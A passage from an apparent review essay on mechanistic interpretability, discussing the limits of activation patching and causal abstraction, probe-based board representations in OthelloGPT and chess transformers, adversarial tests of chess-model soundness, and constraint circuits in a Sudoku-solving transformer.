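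*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* works out when such interactions escape notice. Suppose component A feeds component B, and one number describes the output of each, a and b. On the clean input both are 0, and B copies A, so b = a whenever B is free to recompute. Consider two candidate mechanisms for the output y:

- Additive: y = b
- Interacting: y = b + 2a(b − a)

If the experimenter patches A, B copies the new value, so b − a is 0 and the extra term vanishes. If the experimenter patches B, a stays at 0 and the term vanishes again. Patching only one component therefore cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, however large the patch.

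| Intervention | a | b | y, additive | y, interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1, hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The two mechanisms' outputs differ by 2 in the last row, but that test requires controlling both components at once. The mechanisms also agree on every ordinary input, since b equals a there. The difference between them matters when researchers measure each component's effect separately and then use those measurements to predict what the circuit will do after a change elsewhere.

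The direct test is the four-point contrast. Write Y(u, v) for the output when the experimenter sets A's output to u and B's to v, with 0 for the clean value of each. Then

T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T compares B's effect after a change to A with B's effect when A is clean. If T is zero for every tested u and v, B's measured effect is the same in both cases. When u and v are both 1, T is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the additive mechanism and 1 + 2 − 1 + 0 = 2 for the interacting one.

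How much single patches leave undetermined depends on which mechanisms the researcher considers. In the paper, the candidates are all polynomials up to degree 3 in the outputs of the patched sites. With two sites, each polynomial has 10 coefficients. If the links between sites are linear, patching each site traces one line through the clean state, and a cubic along a line has four coefficients. The two lines share the clean point, so they fix 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 quantities and leave 3 of 10 (30%) undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and 16 fixed quantities, so 71.4% remain undetermined.

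These shares apply to idealised straight-line links, but transformers also contain other kinds. If the link is a normalisation step that rescales activations, a polynomial term must have at least degree 5 to be undetectable. If it is a softmax or a gate, every polynomial term is detectable. Consistent with this, the researchers found no exact blindness in 185 screened runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, but single patches often gave weak evidence. They tested the interaction most likely to be missed, the counterpart of a(b − a) for the link they had measured. In 171 of the 185 runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger on the states reached by joint patching than on those reached by single patches. They chose this analysis after inspecting the runs. The result also shows only how visible an interaction would be if it existed, not whether these models contain one.

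The researchers applied the four-point contrast to the name task in GPT-2 small, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover head as B. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover head's effect on the output by only 2.62% of its typical size, as a root mean square over the tested states. The largest deviation for a single state was 17.4% in the median run. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small contrast in all eight sentence templates.

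This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to add up effects in this circuit. But the experimenters set the Name Mover's output to chosen values, so they did not test whether the S-Inhibition head changes that output, which is how the two interact in the published account. The comparison with control heads, which have no known role in the task, was also inconclusive. Contrasts exceeded ten times the computer's rounding noise in all 281 runs on the published pairs but in only 111 of 268 control runs. The registered plan required a clear comparison, so the researchers call the whole result exploratory.

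Single patches also weren't enough to infer the missing combinations. A cubic fitted to the single-site data predicted the contrasts with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Patching every combination of sites might still leave more than one possible mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then collected every explanation that met the field's usual criteria.

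A network can compute XOR in many ways. One is to compute "A or B" and "A and B", then answer yes if only the first is true. Another is to compute "A without B" and "B without A", then answer yes if either is true. The researchers counted 56 formulas that would fit a network of this depth. The formulas give the same answers but have different intermediate results, as the elimination solver and the local-rule solver do.

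One of the two usual ways to look for a mechanism is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues did this by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. For a reading to be valid, the neuron's activations had to separate into 0s and 1s that matched the gate's output for the neuron's inputs. A circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

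The other way is to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables under intervention. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements of their variables in the network that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm. The successful interventions therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or where its intermediate results were.

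The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method, and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

There might be fewer competing explanations for a language model's behavior, because the model has to use the same components for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a network on several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. XOR is also an extreme case, because an explanation has to account for only four possible inputs, or slightly noisy versions of them. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger models, and choosing the simplest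 explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments.

Whether it matters that several explanations fit depends on how they differ. Two accounts of the Sudoku network might place "2 is ruled out in the corner" in different neurons but both include it as an intermediate result. A researcher could then conclude that the network eliminates candidates without knowing which neurons hold that result. But the conclusion doesn't follow if one valid account includes that variable and another has only local rules, just as the XOR recipes differ in their intermediate gates. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position on which any explanation will do if it predicts and controls behaviour. That standard is sensible for many uses, but it doesn't help decide between reasoning and pattern reuse when both accounts meet it.

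### When the mapping does the computing

Geiger and colleagues' account of implementation becomes trivial if nothing restricts the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

Their maps are reversible. The experimenter translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, replaces the coordinates that stand for one of the algorithm's variables with values from another input, and translates back. The theorem says that for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, there is a map that passes every such test, under five assumptions:

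- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is endless, as with all finite texts.
- Different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in principle, but they cite work suggesting that language models can produce practically all their outputs.

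A patch can succeed on the lookup-table solver for 4×4 puzzles, which has no intermediate results, if the map is complicated enough to do the elimination itself. Such a map could identify the board from the solver's internal copy, compute the candidates for the corner, and output "2 is ruled out in the corner" as one of its coordinates. Suppose the experimenter reverses that coordinate in the original puzzle. A solver that used elimination would then put a 2 in row 2, column 4. The lookup table makes the same move if the map translates the edited coordinates back to a board for which the table lists that move, so it passes as an elimination solver.

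Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm for the name task whose single intermediate variable is the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, patching produced the algorithm's predicted answer 100% of the time, even in models with random weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because such models don't solve the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

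One objection is that these maps overfit, and Sutter and colleagues' results support it. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Testing on new names or digits is therefore a valuable check, and it fits Geiger and colleagues' demand that an explanation predict unobserved cases. New examples alone are not enough, because the maps did generalise to new examples with familiar names, including in random networks. The researcher has to judge how different the test cases must be. The maps also have practical limits. In a task about whether two pairs of items match, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear map, apparently because the map was too small.

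The other reply is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the theorem's construction, since a linear map cannot recognise boards and look up answers. It also gave more sensible results in Pythia, where the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, though they cannot justify the intuition formally. In some cases the linear maps scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may have partly learned the task themselves.

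The restriction to linear maps then needs its own support. If the network stores a variable in a curved form, a linear search may miss it, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network does not compute the variable. A success with linear maps also cannot establish that networks generally encode variables linearly, because the method assumed that from the start. Saurez and colleagues' argument from the linear parts of the transformer gives some independent support. Identifying the component that reads the direction, and confirming this from its weights, would give better support for a particular constraint.

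### Stating the assumptions

Researchers can rarely rule out all these alternatives, but they can state which ones they assume to be false. Lin and Liu (2026) argue that they should, in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support one causal claim over its rivals. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three: the components under study account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate dormant parallel pathways, and the chosen measure reflects the property of interest.

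An audit of ten interpretability papers found that none had a dedicated section on the assumptions behind causal claims, though six discussed some of these assumptions in part. Five papers treated a measure of success, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions behind the claim. Three more did so with caveats. The other two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, separated the measure from the assumptions, and both were critiques of methods.

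In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders again found no sections dedicated to assumptions. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted a measure of success for an assumption, depending on how the researchers resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not tell whether the full papers had a section on assumptions. Their agreement on how much the papers disclosed was also poor (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The ten papers in the earlier audit were a deliberate selection, so neither audit gives a reliable rate for the field.

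Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal. They also want authors to name the strategy that supports the claim, number its assumptions, test or challenge each core one, and explain what would follow if it failed. For the Sudoku patch, the authors would have to explain why they believe the edit used the network's ordinary route and report what happened when they patched the whole component. One objection is that such sections would become boilerplate, but the audit offers a little evidence that open criticism changes practice. Under the stricter coding, two of the seven activation-patching papers substituted a measure for an assumption, compared with all nine papers on causal abstraction or sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into many candidate features). Lin and Liu attribute the difference partly to published work on patching illusions.

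## Board states in models trained on Othello and chess

Kenneth Li and colleagues published the experiments behind the crow analogy in 2023. Their network predicts moves in Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A legal move places a disc on an empty square and traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

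The network, usually called OthelloGPT, has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Because the moves follow no strategy, the best prediction spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves. The list shows where the players put their discs but not each disc's current colour, which can change many times during a game.

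Li and colleagues trained probes with a hidden layer to recover the colour of every square. To change a square's colour, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the square as the new colour, and repeated this layer by layer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports the result on 1,000 test positions. For an altered board with N legal moves, the test counts the illegal moves among the model's top N predictions and the legal moves missing from them. The average fell from 2.72 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. Each wrong move counts as two errors, so this is roughly one wrong move in every 17 positions. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network cannot have been replaying a stored game that led there.

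### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues used probes with a hidden layer because their linear probes did badly. Nanda and colleagues found that the problem was how the squares were labelled. When they relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes recovered almost the whole board.

| Probe | Earliest layer | Best layer |
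|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer; black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear; mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

For comparison, always guessing the most common state of each square at each move scored 61.8%.

The two labellings contain the same information, given whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and white otherwise. This is XOR again, so a weighted sum cannot recover the colour from a network that stores "mine" and the turn separately. The 75% ceiling fits this explanation. About 47% of squares are empty, averaged over a full game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%.

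The relabelling also shows that some of the original probes' success came from computation in the probes themselves, since their hidden layer could combine information about each disc with whose turn it was. The linear probes can compute less, so their success is stronger evidence that the model itself represents the board.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board state more simply, by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors after flipping a disc and 0.02 after erasing one. They also found a direction for "this disc has just flipped". Subtracting it reduced the average from 1.69 errors to 0.49, so the network appears to use both the current board and some record of the latest change.

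Parts of the board state take little computation. A square is occupied once its name has appeared in the list of moves, and a probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step. As with the digits in a Sudoku row, the network only had to gather information already in the input. The discs' colours are better evidence of computation because they depend on which discs have been flipped.

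Even so, the network doesn't always seem to work out the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where the probes had all 64 squares right with the earliest layer where the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler test may be enough to find them. Edits to the board state still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for predicting legal moves.

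The network is also least reliable at the end of the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves and found that it rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. When they put illegal moves into the input, they could use linear probes to identify whether a move was illegal because it was on an occupied square, trapped no discs, or was played out of turn. They leave open whether the network uses this information.

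### Boards that a probe can read but the model does not use

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a series of smaller Othello models. The smallest had one layer and one attention head, and about 95% of its moves were legal. A linear probe recovered the board from this model about as accurately as from the first layer of the full model (90.8%). But when Hazineh and colleagues edited the board representation in one-layer models, the predicted moves did not change to match. In a model with four layers and one head, the edits worked.

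This is a clear case of a state that is decodable but not used, though the architecture made any other result unlikely. In a one-layer model, the layer's output goes straight from the residual stream to the logits. Apart from rescaling, editing the representation of one square there therefore shifts the logits by the same amount whatever the rest of the board looks like. In Othello, the effect of flipping a disc depends on its neighbours, so a later layer has to combine information about the squares.

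The same reasoning helps explain a result from the eight-layer model. Edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probes were still close to their most accurate. The network has probably already used the board state by then, and the information remains in the residual stream.

*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) found a similar mismatch in a retrained copy of the model, using a much more drastic edit. Baldwin used the inverse of the probe to build a complete activation from a board in another game, then overwrote the residual stream with it, which erased anything the probe didn't capture. In about 28,000 tests, the edit worked best after layers 4 and 5, while the probe was most accurate at layer 6. When the edit was made in the middle layers, the network still mostly separated legal from illegal moves on the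 new board, which is strong evidence that the board is most of what the later layers need.

Baldwin's smaller edits had side effects. In one position, changing the disc on A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves, but the directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit also flipped B2. The network then gave B4 a low probability, which was wrong for the board Baldwin intended but correct for the board the probe decoded after the edit.

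Baldwin also trained a model on games in which each player preferred moves near one corner. A probe identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy, but it reached 93% on a model that had not been trained on such games, because the arrangement of the discs reveals the preference. By editing this feature, he could make a new favourite move the model's top prediction, but he could not remove the preference for the old one.

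### Hundreds of narrow rules

Successful edits show that the middle layers of the network hold a usable representation of the board, but not how the network computes it from the moves or derives the legal moves from it.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces how the model computes the board state for one group of squares. A neuron in the second layer implements the rule "if A4 has just been played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards 'theirs'". An earlier neuron blocks this one if B4 is empty. The neuron applies the rule only to these squares, and not to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is also unreliable, because it fires even when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move. Other parts of the network then correct the mistake, and the board state is correct a few layers later.

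Researchers who reverse-engineered the model in 2024 found similar specialisation in the step from board to moves. A move is legal when a straight line runs from an empty square through one or more opposing discs to one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board, or 960 without the four centre squares, where nobody can play. The researchers looked for neurons that fire when any of a small set of patterns that make the same move legal is present, and found 610 with an F1 score above 0.99. F1 combines how often a neuron is right when it fires with how many of the relevant positions it catches, and its maximum is 1. Neurons this accurate in three middle layers alone covered 75.2% of all the patterns.

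Removing these neurons in layers 3 to 6 (counting from 0) lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and changed that of other moves by 0.03%. These small effects could mean that several neurons detect each pattern, or that much of the computation happens elsewhere. In the last layer, removing them raised the corresponding move's probability by 15%, so the pattern neurons there normally lower it, perhaps to keep the predictions even. The researchers' best guess was that the model is a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out a compact algorithm running alongside them.

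Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from at most four questions about the board and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. The network's accuracy stayed high when they replaced the well-explained neurons with the trees, but fell sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

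Singh and colleagues ran a finer test of whether the neurons do what their rules describe. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They ablated the neurons for one pattern and measured the effect in positions where only that pattern made the move legal, and in positions where only the other did. The table gives results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block.

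| Effect on the move's probability | Target pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

The effect is specific, but how specific depends on the measure, with a tenfold difference on the last row and only a twofold difference on the first. The neurons clearly matter for their own patterns, but in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that their account is missing other mechanisms. They mention Jim Maar's work on circuits that carry colour changes from one move to the next, which their short rules do not describe. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 also had no good short rule.

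One objection is that contrasting these rules with a general algorithm is unfair, because a transformer of this depth may not be able to run one. A person following a game updates the board after every move. A transformer would need about one layer per move to do the same, and as Nanda and colleagues note, a game can last 60 moves. For example, if the network finishes the board for move 20 in its fifth layer, the fifth layer can't start from that board at move 21, because its attention heads read what the earlier position held before the fifth layer ran. The sixth layer is the first that can use it.

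The network therefore has to compute many flips in parallel from partly processed earlier information. Rules that are usually right, with later rules to correct them, suit this limitation. The network could also finish one part of the board before the next, but that would waste capacity whenever play stayed in one area. Nobody has shown that a more general method is impossible at this depth, and the rules the network uses would still be narrow if it were. The objection explains why the network might reuse patterns, but it doesn't make the network's method more general.

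The contrast between narrow rules and a general procedure is weak for the step from board to moves. A complete set of 1,036 rules would fit into one layer of 2,048 neurons. A program that checked for "empty, theirs, mine" relative to each square would be shorter to write, but a network that runs in a single pass still needs a copy of the check for every square and direction. As with the 13,440 Sudoku rules, correct moves alone could not show whether a network uses a complete set of narrow rules or something more general.

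### What an edit tests if narrow rules read the board

*othello gpt 1 (2025)* describes a neuron that fires when F2 is empty, F3 is "theirs" and F4 is "mine", and then raises the logit for F2. If an experimenter changes F3 to "mine" in the residual stream, the neuron stops firing and no longer raises that logit. This is consistent with the rules of Othello, which make F2 illegal after the change if no other line makes it legal. Every other neuron that depends on F3 also responds to the edit. If the neurons together cover the relevant patterns, the network's predictions will match the legal moves on the edited board.

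The original paper's result on boards that no game can reach, which most impressed its readers, rules out a lookup table of games or of whole boards, but it is what we would expect from local rules that read a shared board. Such a board is unreachable because of its overall arrangement, while each rule reads only a line of three to eight squares. The 20 million training games, of up to 60 moves each, contain around a billion positions, and short lines recur in them constantly, so an unreachable board can consist entirely of familiar lines.

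The edits also test only how later layers use the board state, because changing the model's representation of F3 skips the step that worked out F3 from the moves. Narrow, error-prone rules could have produced the original value, and the edit would still have the same result.

Baldwin came closer to testing how the network computes the board when he changed the represented turn instead of a square. After he switched the player to move at an early layer, the network rebuilt its board over the following layers with most of the colours exchanged. But the reversal was not exact, and the network gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones. A single procedure that takes the turn as an input should have reversed every disc, whereas many separate rules, each using the turn in its own way, could easily fail to reverse some. The reversal may also have been incomplete because the edit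 did not change every signal that encodes the turn.

The edits still show causal use of the board, but not that one general rule connects the colours to the moves.

### The same board in different models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They then matched the models' internal representations to each other without labelled examples, with accuracy as high as 99%. The models had also learned similar board features, which suggests that the board representation is not a quirk of one network. Yuan and Søgaard regard these results as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies provided.

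The agreement between Yuan and Søgaard's seven models is stronger evidence that training on Othello reliably produces a representation of the board, and it makes the choice of architecture seem less important. It adds little about how the models use that representation, because Yuan and Søgaard did not edit it. The agreement also doesn't count against narrow rules, because all seven models learned from the same kind of game. A new disc in Othello always lands next to an occupied square, so a model could learn which squares are neighbours from the order of moves alone.

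Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on pairs of games. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs. In another, a move removes the trapped discs, and players may move to any square next to one of their own discs. The researchers could edit a network's representation of the board in either variant almost as well with a probe trained on ordinary Othello as with one trained on that variant.

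Another variant kept the rules the same but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average cosine of about 0.03. Rotating the whole space to align them raised the cosine to 0.98, while the same procedure gave 0.68 for random directions. Chawla and colleagues also found a single rotation of the activations that worked at nearly every layer. When they fed the network an ordinary game and rotated its activations partway through, its predictions were nearly perfect for the scrambled version.

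This is good evidence that the board representation is abstract, meaning it doesn't depend on particular tokens. The format was also the same across games with different rules for flipping and for legal moves, so finding it in a network can't show which rules the network applies to the board.

The board representation also has internal structure. The linear probes treat the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of square and state. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a probe that builds these directions from a vector for each square and a vector for each state. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes, and its square vectors reflected the layout of the board. Making several edits at once still produced almost no errors, but the researchers searched for edit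 strengths separately for each test position, which probably makes the edits look more reliable than they are. A shared vector for "theirs" would make it easier for the model to apply one rule to many squares, but the neurons researchers have examined so far mostly respond to particular squares.

Training also affects how strongly a model represents the board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors (2026)* compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which the computation at one position isn't optimized to help with later predictions. The myopic Othello model represented the board much less strongly. The representation may develop partly because the model can reuse it when predicting later moves. But the myopic model also trained less stably and performed worse, so its weaker representation may just reflect weaker play.

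### Chess models that lose track of the rules

Chess has several kinds of pieces, and the legality of a move can depend on a distant attacker, so a complete set of narrow rules would be much larger than for Othello. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer model on online chess games and used linear probes to edit its internal representation of the board. These edits succeeded 88% of the time, judged by the probability the model then gave to legal moves on the altered board. Edits built from sparse autoencoders succeeded 41% of the time.

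They also found that the same position produces similar activations even when different moves lead to it, so the same edit can work in both cases. A true board representation should do this, but Vafa and colleagues had found that an Othello model trained on championship games treats identical boards differently. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025) reports that the size of an edit must shrink exponentially as the input gets longer to keep the output sensible.

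In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tried to get chess models to make illegal moves. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. A single illegal move shows that a model is unsound, so they built opponents that try to force one while playing only legal moves.

The researchers trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six datasets and four training methods. Three datasets contained random games, and the other three contained games played by people or chess engines. Two of the methods were next-token prediction and training on the full set of legal continuations. The other two combined each of these with a linear board probe trained at the same time as the model. On unseen games, the models with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

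Each test started with one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the model's training data. The opponent then played White, and an attack succeeded if the model made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The table shows results for three models trained on ordinary next-token prediction.

| How White chooses its legal move | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
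|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.4% | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| The move the model thinks most likely | 41.9% | 17.2% | 28.7% |
| The move the model thinks least likely | 94.6% | 51.6% | about 7% |
| The move that makes the board probe most wrong | 88.6% | 54.1% | about 6% |
| The move after which an illegal reply is most likely | 99.6% | 97.2% | just under 39% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The last kind of attack was nearly always the strongest, and succeeded 100% of the time against some of them. The model trained on human games seemed much more resistant, but only when games began with a known opening. When Balogh and Jelasity began with 60 random moves instead, the strongest attack succeeded against it 86.4% of the time. Predicting good moves had apparently kept the model close to positions like those in its training data. Another 24 models with the LLaMA architecture were even less sound.

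Some of these failures are weaker evidence about the models' grasp of chess rules than the percentages suggest. For the model trained on 10 million random games, 50.2% of the strongest attacks succeeded because it declared the game over too early, and 44.5% because it made an illegal move. Many models also collapsed after move 150, the length of the longest game in their training data, and those trained on the full set of legal continuations often survived until about then. A network never trained to predict moves that late may fail for reasons unrelated to how the pieces move. Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as a sign that the models have no abstract board independent of the game's length.

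They also examined whether the decoded board affects the moves, and four results suggest that it mostly does not:

- Attacks that misled the probe were often weaker than random moves, although they did make the probe less accurate.
- Training a probe together with the model made the board almost perfectly decodable, but hardly improved the model's resistance to attack. For next-token training on 10 million random games, probe accuracy rose from 95.5% to 100%, while the strongest attack succeeded 97.6% of the time instead of 97.2%.
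- The change to the last layer's activation that would most improve the probe was almost perpendicular to the change that would most improve the move prediction. The average cosine between them was at most 0.034 in every model.
- When an attack on the probe did produce an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. A mistaken board would therefore not explain it.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extracted boards have no causal role in most of the models, but they don't name any exceptions. The fourth test gives the best evidence on this, and it suggests that the most likely exceptions are the weakest models, which were trained on only 500,000 games. Between 26% and 58% of their illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's mistaken board, compared with 2% to 19% for the models trained on large datasets. This is only a correlation, since difficult positions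 could cause errors in both the probe and the move prediction.

Balogh and Jelasity's general conclusion is too strong for their evidence. All their probes read the last layer, where Hazineh and colleagues had found that edits to the Othello board have no effect. If a chess model used its board representation in the middle layers and then chose a move, whatever remained of that representation in the last layer could easily be perpendicular to the final prediction. They also never edited the representation, and Davis and colleagues' successful edits show that a chess model can depend on one. Balogh and Jelasity's results support the narrower claim that the board representation in the last layer has little direct effect on the next move.

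Across the attacks, the models often chose a piece that could not move, perhaps because it was blocked or could not answer a check. They also jumped over pieces and moved kings next to each other. Some of these errors could come from an incorrect board representation in an earlier layer. But in the model trained on human games with a joint probe, nearly 98% of the illegal moves that the probe attack produced were also illegal on the board the probe recovered from the last layer. The model played these moves even though its last layer contained enough information to reject almost all of them.

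## Constraints in a model trained on Sudoku

The evidence that a network applies constraints is stronger for Sudoku than for chess. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied a network that makes few mistakes, and they traced much of the path from the clues to the chosen move. Their study provides the most complete evidence so far that a transformer reasons about constraints.

### Training on a solver's steps

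Shah, Dikkala and colleagues had already trained a transformer of the same shape to write out Sudoku solutions one cell at a time (*Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, 2024). They compared three orders for the cells in the training data: top left to bottom right, random, and the order in which a conventional program filled them in. The program applies seven strategies that people also use, trying the easier ones first. They left out the puzzles it could not solve.

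| Order of cells in training | Cells correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Top left to bottom right | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Solver's order | 94.23% | 87.18% |

All three versions of the data contain the same correct digits. The gap is most likely due to how much work each move requires. In a fixed order, the first empty cell may depend on a long chain of deductions, which the network has to complete before it writes anything. In the solver's order, each digit follows more directly from what is already on the board.

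Shah and colleagues then had the solver choose each cell and the network predict only the digit. The network trained on the solver's order now got 99.02% of cells right, so most of its mistakes had come from choosing cells it couldn't yet fill correctly. The network trained on random order got only 54.57% right with the same help.

The abstract of their paper also mentions candidate sets decoded "through linear probing", but they didn't train a probe. If the solver had k candidates left for a cell, they took the k digits with the highest logits for that cell and measured their overlap with the solver's candidates. On puzzles that the network solved, the overlap ranged from about 93% with 35 filled cells to 99% with 75. This is evidence about the network's outputs. Any good predictor that is unsure of a digit will rank possible digits above impossible ones, whatever happens inside it.

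Kniazev and Fijalkow kept the architecture and used training data with guesses and backtracking, an approach they took from *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025). Their solver first fills every naked single, in random order. It then looks for hidden singles, which are digits with only one possible cell left in some row, column or box. If it finds none, it guesses a digit in one of the cells with the fewest candidates. Special tokens mark where a guess starts and where the solver backtracks from a failed one. After training on 2.7 million puzzles, the network completed 97.5% of 150,000 new grids without an error.

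### From the clues to a move

The probes that recovered the 243 facts about rows, columns and boxes read the network's activations at the marker that ends the clues, before the network has made any move. These probes are perfectly accurate from about the fourth layer on, while probes for the digit in each cell level off at about 80% accuracy.

In the raw list of clues, the contents of each cell are the easiest thing to read, and facts about groups are sums of those contents. The network keeps the sums but partly loses the contents of individual cells, so it has done more than copy its input. It has reorganised the board around the rows, columns and boxes that the rules refer to. Limited space may be one reason, since the residual stream has only 576 dimensions, which is fewer than the 729 combinations of cell and digit but more than the 243 group facts.

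Probes for whether a digit is a candidate in a given cell were also perfect in layers 4 to 6. That adds little, because candidate sets are linear in the group facts, just as they are in the clues. For a given digit, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured an average cosine of about 0.33 between the probe directions for two cells that share one group, and about 0.65 for cells that share two. These values are almost exactly the 1/3 and 2/3 that would result if each cell's direction were the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for its row, column and box.

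They next found that many attention heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one region of the grid, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. These heads lower the logits for digits that the region's rows, columns or boxes already contain and raise the logits for missing ones. To test this, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over 1,280 puzzles and measured the logits of illegal placements, which repeat a digit already in the row, column or box.

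| Head | Its region | Change in illegal logits there | Change in a comparable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

These increases make an illegal placement 2.6 to 5.4 times as likely relative to a placement whose logit stays the same. The effect is modest for a network whose preferred move often has a logit near 17, but several heads can cover the same region, so each needs to contribute only part of the total.

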